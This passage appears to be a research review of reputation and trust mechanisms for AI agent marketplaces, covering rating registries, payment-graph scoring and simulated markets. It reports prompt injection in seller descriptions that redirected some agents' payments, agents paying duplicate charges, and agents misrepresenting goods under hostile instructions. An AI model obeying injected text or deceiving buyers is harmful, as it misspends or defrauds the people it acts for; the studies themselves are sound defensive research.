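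Liu's dataset shows that ratings can be concentrated without being fake. One automated account wrote 645 of the 980 ratings and rated 576 of the 628 agents that had any. Nearly all its ratings concerned whether an agent was online or trustworthy. Liu doesn't judge whether these ratings were authentic. An account that openly checks thousands of agents isn't a Sybil identity, and its results may be accurate. But if B's only rating records that its server responded, agent A can't use it to judge B's reports.

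### Whether buyers should filter the ratings themselves

The developers of ERC-8004 can reply that they never offered the raw average as a trust signal. Ethereum's first draft left scoring to outside services, and the deployed contract calculates a summary only if the buyer supplies a list of reviewers to include. The buyer can also restrict the summary to one label. On this view, the registry is a shared record that buyers are responsible for judging.

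Xiong and colleagues accept that this was the intention but say the tools for it are missing. The services that were supposed to assess reviewers have yet to appear, and the labels have no standard meaning. A scoring service outside the blockchain would also have to use the same ratings, few of which are linked to a purchase.

The defence holds for the design, since a buyer that already knows some honest reviewers can ignore everyone else, including any number of fake accounts. But the reviewers a buyer trusts would cover very little of the market. The average reviewer on Base rated about nine agents, so ten trusted reviewers would cover at most 93 of the 28,592 rated agents. A buyer looking for an unfamiliar seller would usually find no rating from a reviewer it trusts.

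The first draft also contained a safeguard that the deployed version lacks. When a seller accepted a client's task, it had to authorise the client to leave feedback, so a stranger could not post a rating. That would have made it harder to damage a rival, but a seller could still have authorised its own second account, and might have withheld permission if it expected a complaint.

*AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments to unfamiliar agents, notes that the registry also leaves it to buyers to limit how much they spend on the basis of a score. An agent that treats a high score as permission to pay could therefore lose any amount unless its principal has also set a spending cap.

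### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after receiving its comments. To deal with the empty entries, they first recommend a standard test of whether an agent is live, and search tools that hide agents that fail it. Owners could still reserve a name, but buyers wouldn't have to sort through the placeholders.

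To make ratings comparable, they propose a public list that gives each label a unit, a permitted range and a direction, so that software can determine whether a higher number is better. The contract would reject values outside the range. One label would be reserved for overall ratings on a fixed scale. Some projects already do part of this. For example, Nuwa runs a modified version of the registry that forces all ratings into a range from 0 to 100, but this helps only the buyers that use Nuwa.

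For the calculation, they recommend a median or a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values before averaging. They would also limit each reviewer's contribution and give more weight to scores based on many separate reviewers who provide evidence.

A median stops one absurd rating from deciding the result, but it doesn't always resist large numbers of fake accounts better than a mean does. If B has ten honest ratings of 88, raising its score to at least 90 takes two fake ratings of 100 with a mean and ten with a median. If the honest ratings are all 50, it takes forty with a mean and only eleven with a median. A bad seller would therefore find it harder to inflate its score under a mean with a fixed rating range. In both cases the fakes would cost only pennies on Base, so the choice of formula matters less than the price of a rating.

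Xiong and colleagues propose raising that price by requiring each rating to refer to a settled payment or a verified task. If a strict requirement is impractical at first, the registry could report how many of an agent's ratings do and don't have such evidence. The check would have to confirm that the reviewer paid the rated agent before posting, because an unverified reference adds little, as the flagged ratings with proof of payment show.

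They also want influencing a score to cost more when more business depends on it. A reviewer might deposit a stake and lose it if someone successfully disputes the rating, or the registry might weight each rating by the amount the reviewer had paid. But disputes over research reports would be hard to judge, and sellers could inflate the payment weights by paying themselves.

Finally, they recommend a default filter against Sybil identities that caps the total influence of reviewers who share a funder. The cap would have sharply reduced the weight of the 20 wallets on BNB Smart Chain. It would also limit the combined influence of honest customers of a large exchange, unless the filter recognised and exempted the exchange's wallets. With that exemption, an attacker could escape the cap by funding its accounts through the exchange.

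Xiong and colleagues advise against letting agents carry their scores from one network to another until these repairs are in place on each network. Otherwise an operator could easily collect ratings on the network with the weakest checks and use them on the others.

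## Tests on payment records: ratings that cost more to fake

Xiong and colleagues found that a fake rating in the ERC-8004 registry costs a few cents at most, because the reviewer doesn't have to buy anything. Payments can be harder to fake. An operator that moves a dollar between two of its own wallets loses only the network fee, but if it pays an independent seller, it loses the whole dollar. Ramji and colleagues used this difference to build Anduin, a system that rates sellers by who has paid whom.

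Counting payments alone wouldn't give a reliable rating. Ling and colleagues traced 31.6 million x402 payments to a single operator, lnpay, whose 337 linked wallets paid the operator's own account. That account took in $415,765 and sent $408,848 back to the wallet that had funded the others. The payments cost lnpay $6,917, or about one cent for every 46, because facilitators cover the network fees. Some of the payments may have been for real work, since the blockchain doesn't show what a payment was for. But a ranking by number of payments would have put lnpay near the top either way.

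### The payment record

Ramji and colleagues collected 157 days of x402 payments on 16 blockchains, from 23 March to 26 August 2026. The data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 sellers. The median payment was one cent and the mean was about nine cents. The researchers work at Circle, which issues USDC, the stablecoin used in most of these payments. Circle therefore benefits if such records prove useful.

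The record misses some payments in which neither the facilitator nor the seller appears on a public list, and it may become less detailed over time. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes a newer x402 option in which a buyer deposits money once and signs a private voucher for each request, and the seller later redeems many vouchers in one transaction. The blockchain would then show how much the buyer spent, but not how many purchases it made.

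Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but they do not describe removing circular payments among linked wallets. Such circular payments made up nearly two thirds of the traffic that Ling and colleagues studied.

### From payments to a score

Anduin gives each buyer its own ranking. Suppose agent A, which needs a battery report, asks how far it should trust research agent B, which it has never hired. The calculation runs as follows:

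1. List the sellers that A has paid in the past 90 days. These are its known sellers.
2. Find the other buyers that have paid at least one of A's known sellers. These are its co-users.
3. List the sellers that co-users have paid and A has not. These are the candidates, and B is one of them.
4. Draw every route from A to a known seller, on to a co-user and from there to B. Ramji and colleagues call the three links hops, although no task changes hands along them.
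5. Give each link a capacity equal to the money paid between its two ends.
6. Find the largest amount that could flow from A to B through all the routes at once, as if the links were pipes. This maximum flow is B's score.

In this invented example, C sells data and S sells web searches. A knows both, and X and Y are co-users.

| Buyer | Paid to C | Paid to S | Paid to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $2 | nothing |
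| X | $6 | nothing | $7 |
| Y | $1 | $3 | $3 |

Four dollars can flow from A through C and X to B, and two more through S and Y, so B's score is 6. It can't go higher, because all the flow has to leave A through its links to C and S, and A has spent only $6 with them. If a thousand more customers of C hired B, the score would still be 6.

A second ceiling applies to cheats. Suppose a dishonest seller, F, opens a thousand accounts that buy from F all day. These purchases cost F only fees, but they create no route from A until some of the accounts also pay C or S, who keep the money. Ramji and colleagues proved that F's score can't exceed the total its accounts pay to A's known sellers, however many accounts there are. F has to spend at least $6 with C and S to reach a score of 6, which would only tie it with B.

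An earlier design by Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, also treats payments as endorsements. It gives some wallets a starting reputation based on outside information, such as their trading record or social media activity, and passes it along to the sellers those wallets pay. New wallets start at zero, so payments from ten thousand of them add nothing to a seller's score. However, someone has to choose the starting values, and Shi and Joo report no test.

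Their formula also lets rivals lower the reputation a seller receives. That reputation is an average over the seller's payers, weighted by the logarithm of each payment, so payers with no reputation pull it down. If a seller's only income is a $100 payment from a respected wallet, a rival could halve the seller's average by spending $4.64 on 464 one-cent payments from new wallets. In Anduin, extra payers never lower a score.

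### Two looser versions

Many candidates tie at the ceiling set by A's own spending, so Ramji and colleagues relaxed the rule in two ways.

The summed version lets each co-user draw on A's full spending separately. X shares C with A, where A spent $4 and X spent $6, so X can carry $4. Y can carry $1 through C and $2 through S. Each paid B at least as much as it can carry, so B's score is 4 + 3 = 7. X and Y count separately, even though both draw on the same $4 that A spent with C.

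The pooled version multiplies the capacity of A's link to each known seller by the number of co-users that paid both that seller and B. Two co-users paid both C and B, so A's $4 link to C becomes $8. Only Y paid both S and B, so A's link to S stays at $2. X can now carry all $6 that it paid to C, Y still carries $3, and B's score is 9. A heavy spender like X therefore has more influence on the score than A's own dealings with C justify.

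Both versions remove the ceiling set by A's own spending, since A has spent only $6. They keep the other ceiling, so F would have to pay C and S more than $9 to overtake B under the pooled version. Looser scoring can therefore make an attack more expensive by raising the honest scores that the attacker has to beat.

### How the scores performed

Ramji and colleagues froze the record on 21 June 2026, scored sellers on the previous 90 days and checked which new seller each buyer paid first over the next 30 days. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in those 30 days. The test covers the 813 buyers whose first new seller already had at least two paying buyers. Their candidate lists averaged 381 sellers.

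The researchers added a fake seller to the record and calculated the least an attacker would have to spend to put it first on all 813 lists. They compared Anduin with three simpler methods. The first, usage counts, ranks sellers by total traffic. The second, collaborative filtering, is the method behind many shopping recommendations and counts how many co-users have paid a candidate, regardless of how much. The third, co-user spending, adds up the amounts they paid.

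| Rating | Ranked the buyer's next seller first | Cost of first place on every list | Cost as a share of the buyers' spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage counts | 3.7% | $217,539 | 526% |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | 0.9% |
| Co-user spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | almost 0% |
| Anduin, maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | 11% |
| Anduin, summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | 10% |
| Anduin, pooled | 22.8% | $8,259 | 20% |

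The strict score did little better than usage counts because it produced ties for 78% of buyers. The pooled version reached 23.6% when Ramji and colleagues used the logarithm of the amount paid, so that one large payment couldn't dominate a link. In their introduction, they report this 23.6% alongside the 20% attack cost, but the 20% comes from the version that scored 22.8%.

They report no attack cost for the logarithmic version, which is probably easier to manipulate. On a logarithmic scale, an honest co-user's $100 link has a weight of about 4.6. For $5 plus fees, an attacker could get a combined weight of 4.9 by having a hundred fake accounts each pay a known seller five cents.

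Anduin is no better at prediction than collaborative filtering. The gap between 23.6% and 23.2% is about three buyers out of 813, and in the version with the measured attack cost, collaborative filtering is ahead by about three. But Anduin costs 23 times as much to manipulate. Co-user spending is the easiest to manipulate, because one fake co-user can pay the attacker's own seller a large sum and the attacker keeps the money.

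Usage counts look safest in the table only because an attacker would need 12.8 million payments to pass the busiest seller, and the researchers assumed a fee of 1.7 cents for each. This protection mostly disappears where a facilitator pays the fee, as in the lnpay case. Reaching a lower rank also cost much less, at $7,350 for fifth place and $848 for tenth.

The 20% figure is also an average over buyers who spent very different amounts. The largest had spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place on its list for $291, or 2.3% of that. This is far more than the $1.86 needed under collaborative filtering, but the attacker could recover the money if the buyer then gave it a small share of its business. A place in the top 25 on every list would cost an attacker $554, which may be the more relevant figure if agents compare prices among several well-ranked sellers.

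Some of the 813 buyers may also belong to the groups of linked wallets that Ling and colleagues found. A program that pays its operator's accounts in a fixed pattern is easy to predict, and correctly predicting its payments would not be evidence of how well the score guides a real buyer.

### What the ranking leaves out

A buyer that has never paid anyone has no known sellers, so Anduin can't score anything for it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that such buyers start with a curated list. A new seller has no score until a co-user tries it. If several agents share one wallet, the system treats them as a single buyer and mixes their tastes together.

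The protection against fake accounts assumes that none of A's known sellers is hostile. A fraudster could break this assumption by first selling A something cheap and honest. Suppose A buys one query for a cent from a seller that F's operator also owns. F's accounts can now pay that seller and get the money back. Under the strict score, this route adds at most one cent to F's score, because that is all A spent there. The looser versions, which are the ones that predict well, have no such limit, so a thousand accounts, each using A's one cent again, could raise F's score to 10 while paying only fees.

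The proof also assumes that honest co-users have never paid the attacker. A seller that has worked honestly for months has real customers and a real score, and the formula assigns no cost to abusing that score. Anduin makes a reputation expensive to fake, but it doesn't stop sellers like those Gatta and colleagues modelled, which earn a good reputation and then exploit it.

The tests measured whether a buyer went on to pay a seller, and paying is weak evidence of satisfaction. In about half of the buyer-seller pairs in the record, the buyer had paid only once, perhaps because it was disappointed. Repeat payments aren't conclusive either. Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026), in *Agent Money Benchmark*, gave 12 current models money to spend with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude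 Opus 5.5 refused all nine of the requests it received, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine.

In Anduin, a successful double charge strengthens the link between the victim and the cheat. Ramji and colleagues tried counting the number of separate days on which a buyer paid, which would ignore a second charge on the same day. This raised the pooled version's success rate to 25.5%. They left this method out of the attack tests because an attacker would have to spend time as well as money, and they had no way to convert the waiting time into a monetary cost.

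### Limiting the payment instead of ranking the seller

A ranking helps A choose a seller but doesn't limit what A can lose. *AgentValve*, by Zhang, Luo and Kate, uses similar mathematics to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust, measured in money, to others. A payment goes through only if the routes from buyer to seller have enough unused trust to cover it.

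Suppose A trusts X for $4 and Y for $5, X trusts B for $4, and Y trusts B for $3. Together the routes can carry $7, so A may pay B $6. A program on the blockchain transfers the money and reserves $6 of trust along the routes, perhaps $4 through X and $2 through Y. If A reports good work, the reserved trust becomes available again and A gains a direct link to B worth $6. If A reports bad work, the reserved trust is permanently lost. If A reports nothing before the deadline, the program releases the reserved trust.

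This limits how much honest buyers can have at risk with a group of fraudsters at one time. If honest agents have extended the group $20 of trust in total, they can have at most $20 at stake, however many accounts the group runs. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with up to 10,000 fake accounts. Newcomers can buy their first trust from designated honest agents for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A fraudster that pays $10 to enter can therefore steal at most $10 through that trust before complaints use it up.

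A fraud that nobody reports doesn't use up any trust. If B sells A stale prices and A doesn't notice, the trust becomes available again and B can repeat the fraud. If A is pleased with the stale prices, B's limit rises. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their ceiling limits losses at a single moment, not over time. A hostile buyer can also tie up other agents' trust by making payments and withholding feedback until the deadline.

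The system would also reject many honest payments at present. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments between random pairs. For 44 of them, no set of routes had enough capacity. Between 13 and 50 went through, depending on how many routes a payment could use and how long those routes could be. In an artificial network with six links per agent, nearly all the payments went through. Approving one payment on Ethereum costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is tolerable for a $6 report but several times the price of a one-cent query.

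### Checking the work

Payment records don't distinguish between kinds of work. If X buys price data from C and pictures from another seller, Anduin may recommend the picture seller to A, even though A needs a report. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of task an agent does and giving more weight to rigorously checked work.

*AgentReputation* gives the example of a client who needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, 92% of them successfully according to automated tests. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers judged 85% of the audits successful. A single overall score would probably favour the first agent. *AgentReputation* favours the second, because debugging doesn't count towards an audit and expert review counts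 for more than an automated test. The client could also demand a larger stake from an agent with little relevant evidence.

Chishti and colleagues haven't tested the design. They rank an expert review above an automated test but leave open how to measure the difference and how to stop sellers and checkers from colluding. Separate records would also leave many agents with very little history in any one category.

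Checking each job costs money, and the fees on small purchases can't cover it. Escrow under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) relies on an evaluator's approval. Builders in its discussion thread calculated that with a 0.5% fee, most of which goes to the evaluator, the evaluator would earn two cents on a $5 job. The network fee is one to five cents, and the evaluator also has to pay for computing. One project therefore set a minimum job size of $1. On a one-cent purchase, the evaluator would earn four thousandths of a cent and need 250 such jobs to cover the lowest network fee.

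Computing can cost even more. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 used $2.20 of computing and less than a cent of data per financial research question. GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model, used 1.5 cents of computing. Checking an answer may take less work than producing one, and a program can confirm almost for free that a file has the right format. But checking that a price is current may require buying it again from another seller, which doubles the cost.

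A paid approval isn't always good evidence either. In one trial described in the thread, an evaluator approved a job after giving the seller a D and marking its own confidence as insufficient. It had checked the seller's wallet history, which was empty. In *SoK*, Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 12 agent-market systems and standards they examined fully guaranteed that only satisfactory work would be approved. Seven offered some protection under extra conditions, and five offered none.

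The operator of a working agent job market writes in *Accidentally built ERC-8183* that "the evaluator is the whole problem". They recommend settling small tasks in batches and keeping full escrow for more valuable work. Batching spreads the network fee over many purchases, but somebody still has to check the work or accept that most of it will go unchecked.

### Attackers who adapt

The attack costs for Anduin come from a fixed record in which only the attacker acts. Real attackers would have more options. They could run an honest service for a while, as described above, or ask a known seller for a secret refund. An x402 refund is a separate payment, so Anduin would still count the original purchase at full value. Even without a refund, an attacker that buys data from C keeps the data. If it can use or resell them, the attack costs less than calculated.

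Honest participants would change their behaviour too. The buyers in the record chose sellers without Anduin's help. If they had used it, the top-ranked sellers would have won more customers, and those customers' payments would have raised the sellers' scores further. A seller who bought an early lead with fake accounts could then have kept it with payments from real customers. Honest sellers might also start paying for rank, since first place costs about $10 per buyer on average, which may be cheaper than advertising.

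Past x402 traffic suggests that operators respond to such incentives. According to Ling and colleagues, public sites rank services by number of payments, and some digital tokens are promoted using the same figures. When the largest facilitator began charging for each payment on 1 January 2026, traffic began its longest and deepest decline of the period they studied. Several large groups of linked wallets were also shutting down that month, so the fee may not have been the only cause.

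## Simulated markets and field trials: how agents choose and how they are misled

Payment records show whom an agent paid, but not whether it could have found a better seller. In a simulated market, researchers decide what every seller offers and charges, so they can compare each purchase with the best one available. They can also rerun the market with one rule changed to test whether buying agents use the kind of evidence that a trust score provides, and how easily a seller can distract them from it.

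### Choosing a seller in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents represent restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive priced proposals and pay for one. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

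The researchers scored every purchase in dollars. An order that includes everything the customer asked for is worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order is worth nothing. If a dinner costs $10 on average, a suitable one is worth $20. An assistant that buys it for $8 gains the customer $12, while one that spends $8 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for loses the customer $8. Consumer welfare is the sum of these gains and losses over all customers.

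Welfare depended heavily on search. When each assistant received the three best-matching businesses, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. In a more realistic condition, the assistants wrote their own queries and paged through lists of ten. The commercial models (these two plus GPT-4o, GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5) then did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the extras, but did not beat a rule that picks at random among fully suitable businesses.

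Longer lists led to worse choices. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. A marketplace might therefore use trust scores to shorten the list before the agent sees it. This is an inference, because the agents in this market had no ratings to use.

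### The advantage of replying first

When several businesses sent proposals, the assistants accepted the first one between 60% and 100% of the time and the third one hardly ever. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for replying first, although the smallest gap in their results is 4.5-fold, for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors (60% against 13%). GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first proposal every time in some conditions. The order of the search results, by contrast, made little difference to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

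These rates show that the agents didn't wait to compare offers. They don't show how much money customers lost, because taking the first of several equally good offers costs a customer nothing. Customers lose when a worse seller answers faster. The researchers suspect that this contributed to the poor results with long lists, since an assistant that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first.

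A buyer like this may never use a trust score. If agent A asks five sellers for a battery report and hires whichever answers first, B's two hundred good ratings won't help it against a faster seller with no ratings. This too is an inference. A marketplace could address the problem by collecting bids until a deadline and ranking them by a fixed formula, like the one Agent Exchange uses. The score would then count even if the model behind A would have ignored it.

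All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested a related weakness in 28 models, including several from the GPT-5.4 family. Each model chose between real New York hotels shown side by side, with prices and features that varied from task to task. Five small models picked the first hotel on the list 88% to 100% of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 models' choices depended at least partly on the hotels themselves, and the more capable models weighed price and quality more consistently. But every option was visible from the start, so the test doesn't show whether a newer model would wait for a second offer.

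*PriceBench* shows that capable buyers can use a score when they see it next to the price. Kireyev estimated that, for a room at about $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 more for one extra point on a ten-point review scale, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 more and GPT-5.4 Nano $500 more. The amounts changed with the format of the question, but the order of the models did not. The same trust score could therefore be worth several times as much to a seller when its customers run on a different model.

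### Claims that sway a buyer

Bansal and colleagues also let one business manipulate the assistants through its description. The business could invent credentials such as a mention in the Michelin guide, boast of 50,000 satisfied customers, or warn of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. In the two prompt injection tests, the description included text disguised as a system instruction. The milder version was an instruction to choose the business, and the stronger one included an emergency declaration and accusations of crimes and contamination against the business's competitors.

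| Buying model | Invented credentials, popularity and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger version |
| GPT-4o | More payments to the manipulator | Often redirected all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially after false credentials or popularity claims | Often redirected all payments |

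A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, completed too few purchases for a useful comparison. The claims tested were crude, so some models' better results may not carry over to subtler claims.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much one plausible sentence is worth to a seller. They showed a model two closely matched pairs of headphones with the same price and rating, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. With GPT-4o, the claim "chosen by over 10,000 customers" offset a price increase of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product.

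| Buying model | Best-seller, over 10,000 customers | Number one best-seller, over 100,000 customers | Recommended by audio experts | Nine in ten keep it, against one in ten returns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |
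| Jev, a model built to make choices | 2.0% | 15.4% | 1.5% | 0% |

A premium may be small because the model is very sensitive to price, not because the claim has no effect. At equal prices, Claude Sonnet also preferred the product with the expert recommendation. Responding to such a claim isn't always a mistake, since a product's popularity is useful information if the claim is true, but the models had no way to check it.

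The last column of the table matters for how a marketplace presents a trust score. One product was described with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". These mean the same thing, yet GPT-4o would pay 22% more for the first product. It showed no preference when the researchers put a rating on a different scale or changed a percentage into a fraction. A seller might therefore gain by quoting a 90% success rate instead of a 10% failure rate, although the researchers tested product claims, not trust scores.

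Agents also respond to badges that the shop assigns. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) placed "Overall Pick" tags at random on products in a mock online store. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the tagged products, even though the tags carried no information about quality. A label like "verified" beside a seller's name could have the same effect, regardless of the evidence behind it.

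These results suggest keeping the score out of the seller's text. Software could fetch the score from its source and compare it with the principal's threshold, so that the language model never reads the seller's version. Written reviews pose a similar risk, because a hostile reviewer could put a prompt injection in the file linked to an ERC-8004 rating. No experiment described here tested that attack, but the restaurant descriptions worked in much the same way.

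### Whether agents act on what they know

An accurate score helps only if the buyer acts on it. Allouah and colleagues gave agents a choice between products that were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4o failed to choose the higher-rated product in 72% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 29%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose it. Errors were less common when the ratings differed more. A seller that raises its score slightly might therefore gain nothing from some buyers.

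*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) studied scores that agents form from their own experience. Five agents negotiated a series of projects, and a deal needed the support of four of them. One agent's secret goal was for every negotiation to fail. After each game, every agent scored the other four from 0 to 1 and carried only those scores into the next game.

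The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but access to the scores alone did not significantly improve results. When the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores, the share of games that ended in agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points. A principal may therefore need to give its agent both the scores and a rule for using them, such as refusing any seller below a certain score. The experiment involved negotiation rather than shopping, and reaching agreement isn't always a success. With its reasoning turned off and no trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini reached a deal in nearly every game, but in about two thirds of them at least one party accepted less than it would have had by walking away.

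In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) tested reputation in a market closer to the one for research reports. Each customer had a small or a big problem and couldn't tell which. A cheap treatment solved only small problems, and an expensive treatment solved both kinds. A seller could save money by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem, or charge for the expensive treatment and provide the cheap one. Four sellers and four customers, all using GPT-5.1, traded for 16 rounds.

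Some markets let customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, which had small, mixed effects on fraud and no consistent effect on welfare. Customers looked mainly at price and did not consider which treatment would earn the seller more. Similar rules helped more reliably in earlier experiments with people.

This was a hard test for reputation. Everyone knew the market would end after round 16, so a selfish seller had no reason to be honest in the last round and, by the same reasoning, no reason to be honest in the round before. Customers also kept their experiences to themselves, whereas a public trust score would let them warn each other. The results are stronger evidence that agents don't discipline sellers on their own than that a shared score would fail.

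### A resale market with a record of the truth

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which agents both buy and sell second-hand goods. The software records each item's owner and condition, so the researchers can check every listing against these records. They ran three base markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents all running on the same model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini). The items and prices came from public eBay listings.

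They then copied each market as of day 30 and ran the copy for seven more days, with the model under test controlling the same 20 agents. At the first level, ordinary instructions told the agents to describe items truthfully and list only what they owned. The second level added sales and purchase targets with deadlines. At the third, the instructions told agents to get money out of other agents, for instance by listing goods they didn't have. Testing five models at three levels in three markets took 45 runs.

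Wang and colleagues count six kinds of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- confirming a sale before delivery or inspection
- sharing personal details or moving the deal off the platform
- making a false claim about reputation

The middle columns of the next table show how many of each model's agreed sales went through even though the item was missing or worse than described.

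| Model under test | Bad sales, ordinary instructions | Bad sales, instructions to exploit | Attempts to promise an item twice, ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% | 12 |

Under ordinary instructions, the sellers seem to have been careless more often than deceitful. The five models made only 9 attempts to overstate an item's condition and 71 to promise an item twice. The platform made double promises easy because it didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. With deadlines, attempts to promise an item twice rose to 107. Agreed sales also rose, from 916 to 1,084, but that accounts for less than half of the increase.

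Instructions to exploit others affected some models far more than the rest. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition 2 times under ordinary instructions and 677 times under hostile ones. GPT-5.5 tried 4 times under ordinary instructions and 3 times under hostile ones. A model's good record under one set of instructions may therefore be of little use in predicting how it will behave when its operator changes them.

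The agents could rate one another, read profiles and report offenders, yet new failures continued through the last ten days of all three base markets. Wang and colleagues did not run a market without ratings for comparison, so the effect of the ratings is unknown. False claims about reputation appeared in every base market, but no buyer in any run acted on one. The buyers may have checked the sellers' profiles, or they may have ignored reputation.

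Inspections were also a poor way for buyers to catch fraud. Buyers could inspect an item before confirming an in-person sale, but the result nearly always matched the seller's description, whatever the inventory record showed. The researchers recalculated the results as if inspections had worked and buyers had refused bad goods. Hostile instructions had raised average weekly earnings per agent from $20 to $33, but only from $17.65 to $18.18 in the recalculation. Reliable inspections would therefore have removed most of the profit from cheating, if the agents had kept the same tactics.

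Wang and colleagues point out that their simulation has no physical deliveries, human reactions or real photographs, and that each test lasted only seven days. They count only the failures they defined in advance, and they warn against reading the results as fraud rates for a live platform. Copying a market and changing one instruction gives good evidence of what that instruction does, but it can't show how many operators would give hostile instructions in an open market or what tricks they would develop over a year.

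### Agents that have to hire one another

*BazaarBench* deals in goods, but B sells a report, whose quality is harder to judge. In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market for this kind of work. Its 25 agents ran on five small, inexpensive models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, and had skills ranging from programming to finance. Each agent received tasks that it had to hire another agent to do. Sellers submitted sealed bids with a price and a plan. The buyer chose a bid, inspected the finished work and decided what to pay.

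The contract guaranteed the seller half its bid. If B had bid $6 for the battery report, A could have paid anything from $3 to $6. For each agent, the market recorded the share of the bid it paid as a buyer and the share it received as a seller, and these shares served as the agent's reputation. Every six rounds, the software removed the poorest agent and copied the richest. Each run lasted 24 rounds, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times.

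Agents that traded in the market produced better work than agents that did their own tasks. Their surplus per completed task, which is the value of the work minus the cost of computing, was 58% higher. Wealth was also more equal. The Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount, was 0.33 in the market and 0.42 without trade. Over time, trade spread across more pairs of agents and became less concentrated. But hiring also used computing, and a single task did not earn enough to cover the cost of choosing and checking a seller, so the researchers bundled ten similar tasks into each contract.

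Buyers recognised excellent results and complete failures, but they were poor judges of middling work. Among tasks that scored above 0 and below 0.5 out of 1, payment correlated only weakly with quality (0.16). Buyers also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Because reputation depended on payment, each underpayment would have lowered the reputation of a seller that had done its job. A score that only real customers can influence may therefore still be unreliable when those customers can't judge the work.

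Agents that paid more generously tended to finish richer, with a correlation of 0.44. Liu, Shang and Jin interpret this as evidence that the market pushes out bad payers. But wealthier agents may also have been able to pay more, and the researchers did not test a market without reputation.

They did vary other rules. When agents could see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families dropped sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved as expected. Telling agents to be honest or cooperative did not consistently reduce underpayment. Removing three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate, lowered both quality and wealth. That fits the theory that sellers invest less in their reputation when they don't expect to stay, but the removals also disrupted the market in other ways, so the cause is uncertain.

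### Trials with real goods and money

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, then haggled for them in the company's chat system with a budget of $100, without anyone approving the deals along the way. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods. One buyer received a duplicate of a snowboard they already owned.

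Anthropic also ran three shadow versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each amount is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

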